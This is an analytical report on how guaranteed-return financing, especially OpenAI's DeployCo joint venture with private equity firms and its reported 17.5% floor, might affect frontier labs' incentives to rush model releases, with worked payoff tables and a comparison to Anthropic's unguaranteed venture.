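# Guaranteed-return financing and deployment incentives at frontier AI labs

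## Equity, debt and guaranteed returns: how AI labs raise money

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic spend more than they earn and cover the gap with outside money, mostly from investors who buy shares with no promised return. But in May 2026, OpenAI closed a $4 billion joint venture with private equity firms and others, the OpenAI Deployment Company (DeployCo), and reportedly promised the outside investors a minimum return of 17.5%. Such guarantees matter for AI safety because they might affect when a lab releases its models. For example, if a new model needs three more months of safety testing, a lab that has promised investors a set return by a set date might be less willing to wait.

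Promising investors a guaranteed return by a set date could give an AI lab a reason to release models sooner. If the lab must find the money by that date, delaying a release has a downside that a lab without the promise would not face. Whether this matters depends largely on the contract. The promise may have no effect if the sum is tiny beside the lab's other bills, if the investors have no say over releases, or if the funded venture earns its return from models already on sale.

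### What an investor gets for $100

An investor and a lab each put $100 into a new venture. A year later the venture closes and pays out everything it has, which is $80 if it did badly, $180 if it did passably, or $600 if it did very well.

If the investor bought ordinary shares, it owns half the venture and collects half of whatever is there: $40, $90 or $300. Ordinary shares are a residual claim, a right to whatever remains after the venture has paid everyone with a fixed claim. The venture doesn't owe shareholders a particular sum or have to pay them by a particular date.

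Debt is the usual form of fixed claim, which is a right to a set sum by a set date, however well the business does. If the investor instead lends its $100 at 10%, the venture owes it $110 at the end of the year. The lender collects $110 in both the passable year and the very good one. In the bad year it takes the venture's entire $80 and is still $30 short. If a borrower misses a payment, the lender can sue and may push the borrower into bankruptcy, which is a large part of why debt feels different from shares to the people running a company.

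Investors in preferred equity are paid after lenders but before ordinary shareholders, often with a set minimum return. If the minimum is again 10% and the investor can swap its preferred shares for half of the ordinary shares when that pays more, it collects $80, $110 or $300, depending on the outcome. Unpaid preferred shareholders usually cannot force a bankruptcy as lenders can, but the unpaid amount often keeps growing until the company settles it.

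The $110 in this example is a floor, the minimum the investor is promised. In the bad year the investor got only $80, because the venture had nothing more to give. A floor is reliable only if another party, the guarantor, must make up any shortfall, which here is $30. Whether the investor can collect that $30 depends on recourse, the right to collect from the guarantor's other assets and not only from the venture's. A guarantee from a subsidiary with no money is worth little. If the lab itself gives the guarantee, with full recourse, the investor can expect $110 as long as the lab is solvent.

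A cap is the most an investor can receive, and anything above it goes to others. With a cap of $200, the investor receives $200 instead of $300 in the very good year, and the lab, as the other owner, receives the remaining $100.

| What the investor holds | Venture ends with $80 | Venture ends with $180 | Venture ends with $600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary shares (half the venture) | $40 | $90 | $300 |
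| Debt at 10% | $80 | $110 | $110 |
| Preferred equity, 10% floor, no guarantor | $80 | $110 | $300 |
| Same, with a $200 cap | $80 | $110 | $200 |
| Same, with the cap and a guarantor with recourse | $110 | $110 | $200 |

The contract in the last row is legally equity, but it pays like debt over much of its range. If the venture ends with $220 or less, the investor gets $110. Between $220 and $400 the investor gets half, like a shareholder, and above $400 the investor gets $200. So an outsider can learn rather little about the incentives an instrument creates from its name.

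If the 10% floor is an annual rate that compounds until the venture pays, paying three months late raises the sum due from $110 to about $112.65. The venture owes ordinary shareholders no such growing sum. The extra $2.65 affects a model's release only if holding back the model also delays the payout, which is far from certain.

### Why the labs need outside money

Training and running large models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and labs commit to buying that computing power years before they earn the revenue meant to pay for it.

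OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The $21 billion is the operating loss, the shortfall from running the business. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) gives a loss of about $38.5 billion, from the same year's audited accounts. Both figures are correct; the larger one includes charges from OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit into a for-profit company, according to 杨's Chinese-language summary of the accounts, *OpenAI财务数据* (2026).

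Reports of OpenAI's 2026 losses differ in a similar way. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI told investors its operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second, even though revenue had grown by around half. Revenue for the quarter was $10 billion. The loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese digest of the Journal's report. Including that pay brings the loss to $13.5 billion, a figure that also appears in the press.

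Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI ended November with a revenue run rate of roughly $50 billion a year, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's own expectations. A run rate extrapolates a recent period's revenue to a full year, so it can be well above four times the last quarter's revenue. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, and a source familiar with its finances said it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last just under three years at that pace. Because OpenAI is private, all of these numbers come from leaks, which Forlini warns often rest on non-standard measures.

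OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that the company took in another $11 billion on November 6, the first part of a round that valued it at $1.25 trillion, and hoped to raise up to $9 billion more. By early December it was struggling to fill the round, even after lowering both the valuation and the amount it sought.

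Anthropic's figures are more reliable, because the company had to file them with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue had been $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter, mainly because it had bought expensive computing power on short contracts.

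Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company's shares gain value, so do the notes, and the company records the increase as a loss even though it has spent no cash. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that such charges made up $94 billion of a $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion. The operating loss and upcoming bills are therefore better guides than the net loss to how badly a lab needs money.

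Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, with $70 billion of it due within twelve months. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. In July, The Information put OpenAI's commitments at more than $665 billion.

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, then sold shares in a public offering in November. The offering came to about $93.5 billion, more than the $81 billion in press reports, because the banks running it used their option to buy extra shares. Anthropic itself received $91.6 billion of that, and seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately (Anthropic, 2026). Together with the September balance, the money from these two share sales comes to about $264 billion before fees, less than a third of what the company has committed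 to spend.

Everyone who bought Anthropic stock in November holds a residual claim, so the company does not owe them a minimum return or payment by a set date. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company also has $6.2 billion in ordinary debt, but that borrowing has become more expensive for the whole sector, partly because lenders doubt that AI companies have a clear path to profit.

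DeployCo looks small next to these sums. Its $4 billion would cover about a month of OpenAI's cash burn in 2026, which is probably the simplest reason to doubt that the guarantee could sway a decision about a major model. But a lab is most likely to offer guarantees when other money is hard to get. If buyers of ordinary shares hold back, as they seem to have done in OpenAI's latest round, and lenders charge more, a promised return becomes a more natural way to attract investors. It is unclear whether OpenAI or anyone else will use guarantees on a larger scale.

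### Investors who are also customers

A private equity firm raises money from pension funds, insurers and other large investors and uses it to buy companies, usually taking full ownership or a controlling stake. It tries to sell them at a profit some years later. The companies it owns at any one time are its portfolio companies. A large firm may have dozens or hundreds of them, in businesses as different as dental clinics and payroll software.

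The companies that private equity firms own are potential customers for AI labs. Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* described ongoing talks between OpenAI and firms including Advent International, Bain Capital, Brookfield and TPG, and between Anthropic and a separate group that included Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Permira. Going through the owners is much faster for a lab than approaching each company separately, and business customers tend to pay more and to keep paying. The private equity firms were interested because they own many software companies whose products AI threatens, and many other companies that do not know how to use AI. These companies can easily buy a licence, but more than a few chief executives had complained of losing time and money on failed AI experiments.

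OpenAI planned a majority-owned subsidiary staffed by "forward-deployed engineers", who work inside a customer's business and fit the model to it. The private equity firms would be minority investors and the first customers. Axios compared the plan to Avanade, a joint venture that Microsoft and the consulting firm Accenture set up in 2000 to install Microsoft's products in large companies.

Unlike an ordinary lender, a private equity firm can steer its own companies towards the venture's services and so help produce the return it has been promised. To the extent that it does, the venture can deliver that return without the lab having to release anything new.

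### Releasing a model and installing one

People in the industry use "deployment" both for releasing a new model and for installing an existing one, and the difference is important here. A release makes a model available for ordinary use outside the lab for the first time, and follows safety testing of the kind in the opening example. An installation fits a model already on sale into a customer's business by connecting it to the company's records, writing software around it and teaching the staff to use it.

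Pressure to deploy models to more customers need not affect when new models are released. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from the volume of data its models process for customers, and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Under that kind of pricing, a lab earns more when an insurer moves its claims handling onto a year-old model. A lab that has to meet a guaranteed minimum return can therefore send engineers to more customers. That may carry its own risks, for example if a hurried team gives a model access to systems the customer has not secured, but it is a different problem from cutting short the tests on a new model.

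Still, the two are connected. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's growth slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after it launched a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, Deutscher reported. The autumn stall followed a poor reception for GPT-6.2, and one early tester publicly recommended a rival's model for coding instead. If customers will drop a model once a competitor's is better, a venture that makes its money installing models needs the lab to keep releasing new ones. The evidence for this is weak. Brockman also credited coding tools and a workplace product for the recovery, and nobody outside the company can separate these effects. New models also do not always raise revenue immediately. Anthropic said that contractual discounts and the price cuts that came with new model versions reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

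### What an assessor has to find out

A guaranteed return can change how much a lab would lose by delaying a new model for three more months of testing. The effect depends on how much the lab promised, by what date, and whether the return relies on the new model or only on installing old ones. It also depends on who pays if the venture falls short. If nobody guarantees the minimum return, the lab risks only its stake in the venture, but if investors have full recourse to the lab, they can also claim the rest of its money.

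A calculation like that gives the direction of the incentive and perhaps its rough size, but it cannot show that managers respond to the incentive. The assessor therefore also needs evidence of whether companies under this sort of financial pressure have hurried or cut back on safety. If they have, the next question is what could stop a lab from doing the same. Possible safeguards include a safety commitment (a published or legally binding undertaking to test, restrict or withhold a model under stated conditions), a board with the power and the duty to delay a release, and a clause in the investors' contract that moves the payment date when a release has to wait.

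## The OpenAI Deployment Company deal: what investors were promised

No party to the DeployCo deal appears to have published the contract. OpenAI has confirmed who most of the investors are, roughly how much money went in, and that it controls DeployCo. Reports of the 17.5% minimum return, the cap on profits and the five-year exit rely on unnamed people who spoke to journalists between March and May 2026, some while the two sides were still negotiating.

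### How the terms became public

On March 16, Bloomberg's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026) described OpenAI's advanced talks with TPG, Brookfield and Bain Capital. The private equity firms would invest about $4 billion at a pre-money valuation (a company's agreed value before new investment) of roughly $10 billion.

Reuters reported the guarantee a week later in *OpenAI sweetens private equity pitch amid enterprise turf war with Anthropic* (2026). Two people familiar with the talks said OpenAI was offering a minimum return of 17.5%, and three said it was offering early access to its newest models. The package also included seniority over other partners in the venture and "downside protection", a loose phrase for terms that limit an investor's losses. OpenAI, TPG and Advent declined to comment.

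In April, the Financial Times' *OpenAI in talks to commit up to $1.5bn to private-equity joint venture* added that the investors would commit their money for five years and that the 17.5% was an annual rate, which one source called "a floor". According to summaries of the same report by Quartz and The Next Web (*OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo*), OpenAI would contribute $500 million, with an option to add $1 billion later, and would hold super-voting shares.

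After the deal closed in early May, Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* reported that backers could leave after five years with a "17.5% gain guaranteed by OpenAI". Their profits were capped, but the reporter had not learned the level.

OpenAI (2026) announced DeployCo on May 11, with an initial investment of more than $4 billion. It described the company as majority-owned and controlled by OpenAI, but gave no valuation, minimum return, cap or exit date. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* repeated the minimum return and the cap and noted that the announcement included neither.

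Three newsrooms reported the 17.5% guaranteed return from their own sources, and most other coverage repeats their reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) treated a Yahoo Finance article as confirmation, but that article cited Reuters, not OpenAI. TPG declined to comment on guaranteed returns, according to Private Equity Wire's *TPG frames OpenAI partnership as standard operating model for PE firm*. The guarantee very probably exists, since nobody involved seems to have denied it and the reports agree on the number. The terms that only Reuters reported, in March, are less certain, because the two sides could have dropped or changed them before signing.

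| Term | What journalists or OpenAI reported | Source | Has OpenAI confirmed it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | 19 firms, led by TPG | OpenAI | Yes, but it named only 15 |
| Initial investment | More than $4 billion | OpenAI | Yes |
| Valuation before the new money | About $10 billion | Bloomberg, Reuters, Axios | No |
| OpenAI's own cash | About $500 million, with an option on $1 billion more | Financial Times; Axios for the $500 million | No |
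| Control | OpenAI owns a majority and controls the company | OpenAI | Yes |
| Super-voting shares | OpenAI holds them | Financial Times, as relayed by The Next Web | No |
| Floor | 17.5%, guaranteed by OpenAI | Reuters, Financial Times, Axios | No |
| Cap | Exists, level unknown | Axios | No |
| Exit | After five years | Financial Times, Axios | No |
| Seniority | Ahead of other partners in the venture | Reuters, before signing | No |
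| Early access to new models | Offered to private equity firms | Reuters, before signing | No |

### Who put in what, and who controls it

TPG leads the investors, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. The other founding partners are B Capital, the Spanish bank BBVA, Emergence Capital, Goanna, Goldman Sachs, SoftBank Corp., Warburg Pincus and WCAS. Three consulting firms, Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey, also invested. OpenAI left four investors unnamed. One may be Dragoneer, an investment firm mentioned in *OpenAI Reportedly Secures Over $4 Billion For New Joint Venture* (Chowdhry, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

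Outsiders supplied most of the cash, but OpenAI owns most of the company. If DeployCo was worth $10 billion before the deal, $4 billion of new money would buy 4/14 of it, or about 29%. Most of the rest presumably went to OpenAI in exchange for non-cash contributions such as its name, engineers and models. Super-voting shares carry more votes than ordinary ones, so OpenAI could keep control even if its stake later fell below half.

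On these terms the investors cannot outvote OpenAI inside DeployCo, let alone inside OpenAI itself, which is a good reason to doubt that they could push directly for an early model release. But a contract can also give an investor influence, for instance through a right to veto the annual budget, and the public reports do not cover such rights. Reuters' sources suggested that only lead partners would get board seats.

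It is unclear how much money the guarantee covers. The Financial Times reported that outside investors would put in "another $4bn" on top of OpenAI's contribution. But on its August earnings call, TPG (2026) described the $4 billion as money it had committed "together with OpenAI" and the other firms, which seems to include OpenAI's $500 million in the total. In that case, outsiders supplied closer to $3.5 billion. It is also unclear whether all 19 investors have the guarantee. Reuters described an offer to private equity firms, and a consulting firm that joined late and invested a small amount may have accepted terms without it.

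### What the 17.5% could mean

Axios' "17.5% gain" could be read literally as the total over five years. An investor who put in $100 would then get back $117.50, a return of about 3.3% a year. The Financial Times reports 17.5% a year, which would give the same investor $187.50 after five years with simple interest, or about $224 with compound interest.

The 17.5% return is much more likely to be an annual rate. Reuters described it as significantly higher than typical preferred instruments pay, a comparison that makes sense only for a yearly rate. Whether the return compounds is still unknown, and compounding would add about $36 to the final payment on every $100 invested. The Next Web put OpenAI's exposure at up to $700 million a year, but that figure is just 17.5% of $4 billion, so it doesn't settle the question.

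What OpenAI might owe also depends on the form of the guarantee. Axios described investors leaving with a guaranteed gain, which resembles a put option, a right to sell shares back at a set price. If that is the arrangement, OpenAI might have to buy out every investor at once in 2031, even if DeployCo is doing well but has little cash. The Next Web instead described a minimum return on preferred equity, with OpenAI covering any shortfall. OpenAI would then pay only what DeployCo could not.

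TPG's earnings call contains some weak evidence about the form of the investment. TPG invested through three of its strategies, including Hybrid Solutions, which it groups with its credit business as a source of flexible capital for companies. The firm's president, Todd Sisitsky, said it was excited about "the structure of the investment" as well as its merits. Both facts fit an instrument between debt and shares, but they would also fit several other arrangements.

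Even less is public about what happens if OpenAI does not pay. The reports do not identify which OpenAI entity gave the guarantee, so investors could have a claim against the whole group or only against a subsidiary. It is also unclear whether OpenAI may pay in shares, which would save cash but dilute its other shareholders. Nor is it clear whether investors could only sue for the missing money or could also take over DeployCo, which would put them in a stronger position.

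The level of the cap does not appear to be public either. The closer it is to the floor, the more the investment resembles a five-year loan. The Next Web argued that the private equity firms would earn more from a spectacular success than a traditional structure would have allowed. This is hard to reconcile with a cap, since ordinary shares have none.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing on June 8, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*, and a public version of the filing could show how the company accounts for the guarantee. For listed companies, US rules generally keep shares that investors can force a company to buy back separate from ordinary equity on the balance sheet. An unconditional duty to buy them back on a fixed date counts as a liability. Where OpenAI puts the DeployCo stake on its balance sheet would therefore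 be a useful clue to what it promised.

### Why OpenAI offered it and who turned it down

OpenAI was raising far larger sums from other investors at the time, and it mostly wanted customers from the private equity firms. DeployCo's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, by OpenAI's count. Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group told Reuters that a company finds it much harder to switch to a competitor once it has built a customised model into its systems, so the first lab to supply one has an advantage.

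The venture was also supposed to make OpenAI look better to future shareholders. Engineers who spend months inside a customer's business are expensive, and two of Reuters' sources said a joint venture could absorb those costs before a listing. It could also report its results separately, which would make OpenAI's business easier to explain to investors. But US accounting rules normally require a parent company to include a subsidiary it controls, so the cost of DeployCo's engineers would still appear in OpenAI's consolidated accounts. Outside investors do, however, supply the cash and bear part of any reported loss, at least until the guarantee comes due.

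The investors got protection and, if the March terms survived, access. Axios reported that they wanted help for the companies they own and a share of a consulting business that could be very profitable. Reuters reported that some also felt pressure from their own investors to show that they had a plan for AI.

"Early access" could mean anything from a briefing about future products to use of an unreleased model. OpenAI wrote that DeployCo's engineers would build for "where OpenAI's frontier capabilities are headed", which they could do with only a briefing. The difference matters for safety testing if customers receive a model before the tests are finished.

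At least two private equity firms declined to join either OpenAI's venture or Anthropic's. One was Thoma Bravo, among the largest buyers of software companies. Its managing partner, Orlando Bravo, questioned the long-term profits of such ventures, according to a person familiar with the decision. Many of the firm's companies were already using AI tools. Other sceptics pointed out that a large private equity firm can deal directly with OpenAI and Anthropic without investing. With technology valuations down, they also doubted that the ventures would add much revenue.

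These refusals are a little surprising given the guaranteed 17.5% return, though it is unclear whether Thoma Bravo received that offer. If it did, it may have disliked the cap or the five-year commitment. Reuters mentioned concerns about economics and flexibility but did not tie them to particular terms. Firms that thought they could get the technology without the deal had little reason to value early access or help from engineers, so they had to justify the investment by its return alone.

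TPG's David Trujillo said the arrangement is non-exclusive, so companies that TPG owns can also buy from OpenAI's competitors. The Next Web's description of them as a "captive" customer base is therefore too strong. TPG has a financial reason to favour DeployCo, but a weaker one if it expects OpenAI to pay the minimum return anyway.

### Anthropic's venture without a guarantee

Anthropic set up a similar company at almost the same time, on quite different terms. It started with $1.5 billion, which Axios reported was also its valuation. Anthropic is a minority shareholder on a par with Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, and each of the three committed about $300 million, a fifth of the total. The other backers include Apollo, General Atlantic, GIC, Leonard Green, Sequoia Capital and Goldman Sachs, the only firm to invest in both ventures.

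Reuters' sources said in March that Anthropic was offering no guaranteed return. If that was still true at signing, Anthropic can lose its $300 million investment but owes the other investors nothing if the business fails. Because it does not own a majority, it may also be able to keep the venture's engineers out of its consolidated accounts, which OpenAI probably cannot do with DeployCo. In return, Anthropic gave up majority ownership and most of the potential profit.

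The company is now called Ode and had about 160 engineers in August, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. It bought the startup Fractional AI in May and plans to sell well beyond private-equity-owned companies.

The comparison suggests that a lab can attract private equity money for this kind of work without promising a minimum return. But the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI raised more than twice as much, at a $10 billion valuation for a business that had barely started. OpenAI may have promised a minimum return to get that valuation. An investor who doubts that a company is worth $10 billion can still accept that valuation if someone else agrees to cover the loss.

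### What DeployCo has done since May

DeployCo has grown mainly by buying other firms. Its first purchase was Tomoro, an AI consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Tomoro had worked for Tesco, Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. OpenAI announced the deal when it announced DeployCo. In July DeployCo agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*). Both deals are consistent with the statement by Ropes & Gray (2026), the law firm that represented Advent and Bain, that DeployCo would use its money to expand and acquire companies.

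According to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the two purchases had given DeployCo hundreds of engineers by late July, and OpenAI was lending it more. DeployCo was still choosing its first customers and planned to favour companies with a long relationship with OpenAI.

On its August earnings call, TPG named one of those customers: Conservice, a company it owns that manages utility bills for other businesses. DeployCo is automating how Conservice takes in bills and resolves unusual ones, and is using machine learning to improve its quality control. TPG's chief executive, Jon Winkelried, said the partnership was "already unlocking value" across the firm's companies, but gave no figures.

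The best-documented result comes from BBVA's work with OpenAI's in-house team rather than with DeployCo. The bank had spent months building a tool to analyse credit risk when an engineer from that team suggested a different design, including AI agents that check other agents' work. The bank's head of risk transformation said accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. BBVA is also an investor in DeployCo, so it has a reason to praise this kind of work.

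All of this is installation rather than the release of new models, and a shortage of people seems to be holding it back. Sisitsky told analysts that demand for engineers who can do such work far exceeds supply. OpenAI's in-house projects use teams of one to five and last from months to years. If DeployCo has 300 engineers and puts three on each project, it can serve about 100 customers at a time, a small fraction of the 2,000 businesses its partners sponsor. A new model would not remove that constraint unless it let each engineer do much more. Still, OpenAI promotes DeployCo partly on its closeness to future models.

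It is also unclear how DeployCo's profits relate to the value it creates for OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that DeployCo charges its clients to build AI into their businesses. If clients' payments for using the models go to OpenAI, DeployCo could earn little while OpenAI earns a lot. OpenAI might then have to make up the investors' shortfall even though the venture was a success for OpenAI.

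### Terms to look for in any such deal

DeployCo's public record leaves most of these points open. An assessor with access to the contract should check the following.

- Whether the minimum return is a yearly rate or a total, whether it compounds, and how much of the investment it covers.
- When investors can demand payment, whether the lab can postpone it, and what postponement costs.
- Which legal entity gives the guarantee, which assets stand behind it, and whether it can pay in shares instead of cash.
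- What investors can do after a missed payment, especially whether they can take control of the venture.
- Where the cap sits, and whether it is a sum of money, a multiple of the investment or a yearly rate.
- Whether all investors have the same terms, and who gets paid first if money runs short.
- Which board seats and vetoes investors have, and whether any of them reach the lab itself.
- Whether the lab has promised particular models by particular dates, or access before it finishes testing.
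- Which revenue counts towards the return, and who sets the price the venture pays for the lab's models.

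## Who gains and who pays at each outcome

One formula covers most of the financial terms of a deal like DeployCo. When the investors leave, they get the value of their share of the company, but no less than the floor and no more than the cap.

Let V be the value of the whole venture when the investors leave and a the fraction of it they own. F is the floor and C is the cap, both in dollars. The investors receive

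min(max(aV, F), C)

where "max" picks the larger of two numbers and "min" the smaller. In the $100 example, a was one half, F was $110 and C was $200, so a venture that ended with $600 paid the investor min(max($300, $110), $200), or $200. The formula assumes that the cap is no lower than the floor and that somebody actually pays the floor.

### A share, a put and a call

The same payoff can be split into an ordinary share, a put option and a call option, which is a right to buy at a set price. In symbols, the investors hold

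aV + max(F − aV, 0) − max(aV − C, 0)

The first term is an ordinary share of the venture. The second is a put option, which lets the investors sell their shares for F even if the shares are worth less. The guarantor wrote this option and so pays the difference. The third term is a call option that the investors gave up, which works as if OpenAI could buy their shares for C even if the shares are worth more. Traders call this combination a collar.

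At most one of the two options pays out at any given value of V. The guarantor risks having to pay on the put, and the investors gave it the call as part of the exchange. Both options become more valuable when the venture's future is more uncertain. Because OpenAI wrote the put and holds the call, extra uncertainty could help or hurt it, depending on where the floor and the cap lie.

The payoff also equals a loan that repays F, plus whatever the shares gain between the floor and the cap.

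### What the floor comes to in 2031

To put numbers on DeployCo, we assume that the outside investors paid in the whole $4 billion at the start and own 4/14 of the company, and that OpenAI owns the rest. We also assume that nobody takes money out until the investors leave in 2031.

If the 17.5% is an annual rate that compounds, the floor grows from $4 billion to about $8.96 billion over five years. The annual increase rises from $0.70 billion in the first year to $1.33 billion in the fifth. The other readings of the 17.5% give much smaller sums.

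| Reading of the 17.5% | Floor after five years | DeployCo value above which the floor stops binding | Growth needed from $14 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual, compounded | $8.96 billion | $31.4 billion | 17.5% a year |
| Annual, not compounded | $7.5 billion | $26.3 billion | 13.4% a year |
| A single gain over five years | $4.7 billion | $16.5 billion | 3.3% a year |

On the first reading, ordinary shares would match the guarantee only if DeployCo's value grew by 17.5% a year. The investors bought in at a valuation of $14 billion, including their own money, so their shares rise in value at the same rate as the company. But $14 billion is a negotiated price. If DeployCo was really worth $7 billion on its first day, its value would have to grow by about 35% a year to reach the $31.4 billion needed to match the guarantee.

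It is unclear whether the investors paid everything at the start. OpenAI called the money an initial investment, which suggests that they did. But The Next Web described the private equity firms as putting in roughly $4 billion over the five years, and these firms often commit money first and pay it in later. If they paid $0.8 billion at the start of each year, and each payment earned 17.5% only from then on, the compounded floor would be $6.7 billion.

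If the $4 billion includes OpenAI's own $500 million, outsiders put in $3.5 billion and own a quarter of DeployCo. The compounded floor falls to $7.8 billion, but it still exceeds the value of their stake until DeployCo is worth $31.4 billion, because their stake shrinks in the same proportion as the floor.

The return might also be due in cash every year, though no report says that the deal works this way. The Next Web compared the deal to an income-oriented investment that private equity firms could assess like a credit fund, which would fit yearly payments. OpenAI or DeployCo would then owe $0.7 billion a year, plus the original $4 billion in the last year. The total would be $7.5 billion, the same as without compounding, but the first payment would be due in 2027 instead of 2031.

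The rest of the arithmetic uses the compounded floor of $8.96 billion, which is the most expensive reading for OpenAI.

### Five outcomes for DeployCo

The real cap is unknown, so the table below uses a hypothetical cap of three times the money invested, or $12 billion. Investors would reach it if DeployCo were worth $42 billion. In the table, OpenAI pays the floor in full, and its columns show the value of its stake minus anything it has to pay the investors. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

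| DeployCo's value in 2031 | Investors, plain shares | Investors, floor and invented cap | OpenAI, plain shares | OpenAI, floor and invented cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 8.96 | 0 | −8.96 |
| 14 | 4.00 | 8.96 | 10.00 | 5.04 |
| 31.4 | 8.97 | 8.97 | 22.43 | 22.43 |
| 42 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 30.00 | 30.00 |
| 100 | 28.57 | 12.00 | 71.43 | 88.00 |

If DeployCo is still worth $14 billion in 2031, ordinary shareholders would just get their money back. The investors with the guarantee would more than double theirs, and the extra $4.96 billion would take away about half of OpenAI's $10 billion stake. If DeployCo is worth nothing, OpenAI would lose its stake and owe the full $8.96 billion.

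A very successful DeployCo has the opposite effect. At $100 billion, the cap moves $16.6 billion from the investors to OpenAI. OpenAI has in effect accepted a worse result in bad and mediocre outcomes in exchange for a better one in excellent outcomes.

With this cap, the investors earn at least 17.5% a year and at most 24.6%. They have an ordinary shareholder's exposure only when DeployCo is worth between $31.4 billion and $42 billion. A higher cap would widen that range. The 17.5% floor compounds to 2.24 times the investment over five years, so if the real cap is lower than that, say twice the investment, the return cannot compound for the full five years.

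### Who gets the next dollar, under three guarantors

The totals show who does well overall, but incentives depend more on who would gain if DeployCo became slightly more valuable. That depends on who guarantees the minimum return.

Suppose first that only DeployCo guarantees the return, and that the investors are paid before OpenAI. The investors are entitled to DeployCo's entire value, up to $8.96 billion, but they cannot claim any shortfall from OpenAI. If DeployCo ends up worth $5 billion, they get $5 billion and OpenAI gets nothing.

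The investors also get $8.96 billion in that case if OpenAI is solvent and they have full recourse to it. OpenAI has to pay the $3.96 billion shortfall.

If OpenAI were close to insolvency, it would owe the same amount but could not pay all of it. Suppose it pays its creditors 30 cents per dollar owed. The investors then collect $5 billion from DeployCo and about $1.2 billion from OpenAI, or about $6.2 billion in all.

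| DeployCo's value | Investors' part of the next dollar: DeployCo alone pays | Investors' part: solvent OpenAI pays | Investors' part: OpenAI pays 30 cents per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below $8.96 billion | $1.00 | $0 | $0.70 |
| $8.96 billion to $31.4 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $31.4 billion to $42 billion | $0.29 | $0.29 | $0.29 |
| Above $42 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The rest of each dollar goes to OpenAI or, if it is failing, mostly to its other creditors.

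If OpenAI is the guarantor and remains solvent, the investors gain from an extra dollar of DeployCo's value only when the company is worth between $31.4 billion and $42 billion. Outside that range, OpenAI gets the whole dollar. With plain shares, it would get 71 cents. If DeployCo's value fell from $14 billion to zero, OpenAI would lose $14 billion, although it owns only $10 billion of the company.

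A full guarantee from a solvent parent discourages gambling inside the venture, since the parent bears the loss if a gamble fails. People often worry that a company with fixed obligations will gamble because others would bear the loss. That worry applies much more when only DeployCo backs the guaranteed return, or when OpenAI might go bankrupt.

The investors therefore need to know whether OpenAI would still be solvent if DeployCo failed. The two companies depend on the same models, and partly on the same customers. If businesses left for a competitor's model, DeployCo would lose value just as OpenAI was losing revenue, so the guarantee would be least reliable when the investors needed it. Bankers call this wrong-way risk. But DeployCo could also fail for reasons of its own, such as overpaying for the consulting firms it buys or spending more on engineers than customers will pay for their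 work. OpenAI might then still be able to cover the shortfall.

If OpenAI is failing, the investors' return also depends on whether they are paid first. The table assumes that they can take DeployCo's value before OpenAI or its creditors do, a term that Reuters' sources described only before the signing. Without that priority, if DeployCo is worth $14 billion, the investors have shares worth $4 billion and a $4.96 billion claim on OpenAI. If the claim pays 30 cents on the dollar, they end up with about $5.5 billion in total, compared with $8.96 billion if they are paid first.

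### What the guarantee was worth on the first day

If OpenAI pays what it owes, the investors get at least the floor, so their stake is worth at least as much as OpenAI's promise of $8.96 billion in 2031. The value of that promise depends on how risky OpenAI is. One possible comparison is TCAP, a TPG fund that lends to mid-sized companies. TPG reported on its August earnings call that the fund had returned 9.9% after fees over the past year. If investors considered OpenAI's promise about as risky as those loans and wanted the same return, the promise would have been worth about $5.6 billion on the first day. They paid $4 billion for both the promise and the chance of a further gain.

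One explanation is that the difference of about $1.6 billion paid for other things OpenAI wanted, such as customers and a high valuation for DeployCo. OpenAI's own shareholders bear the cost.

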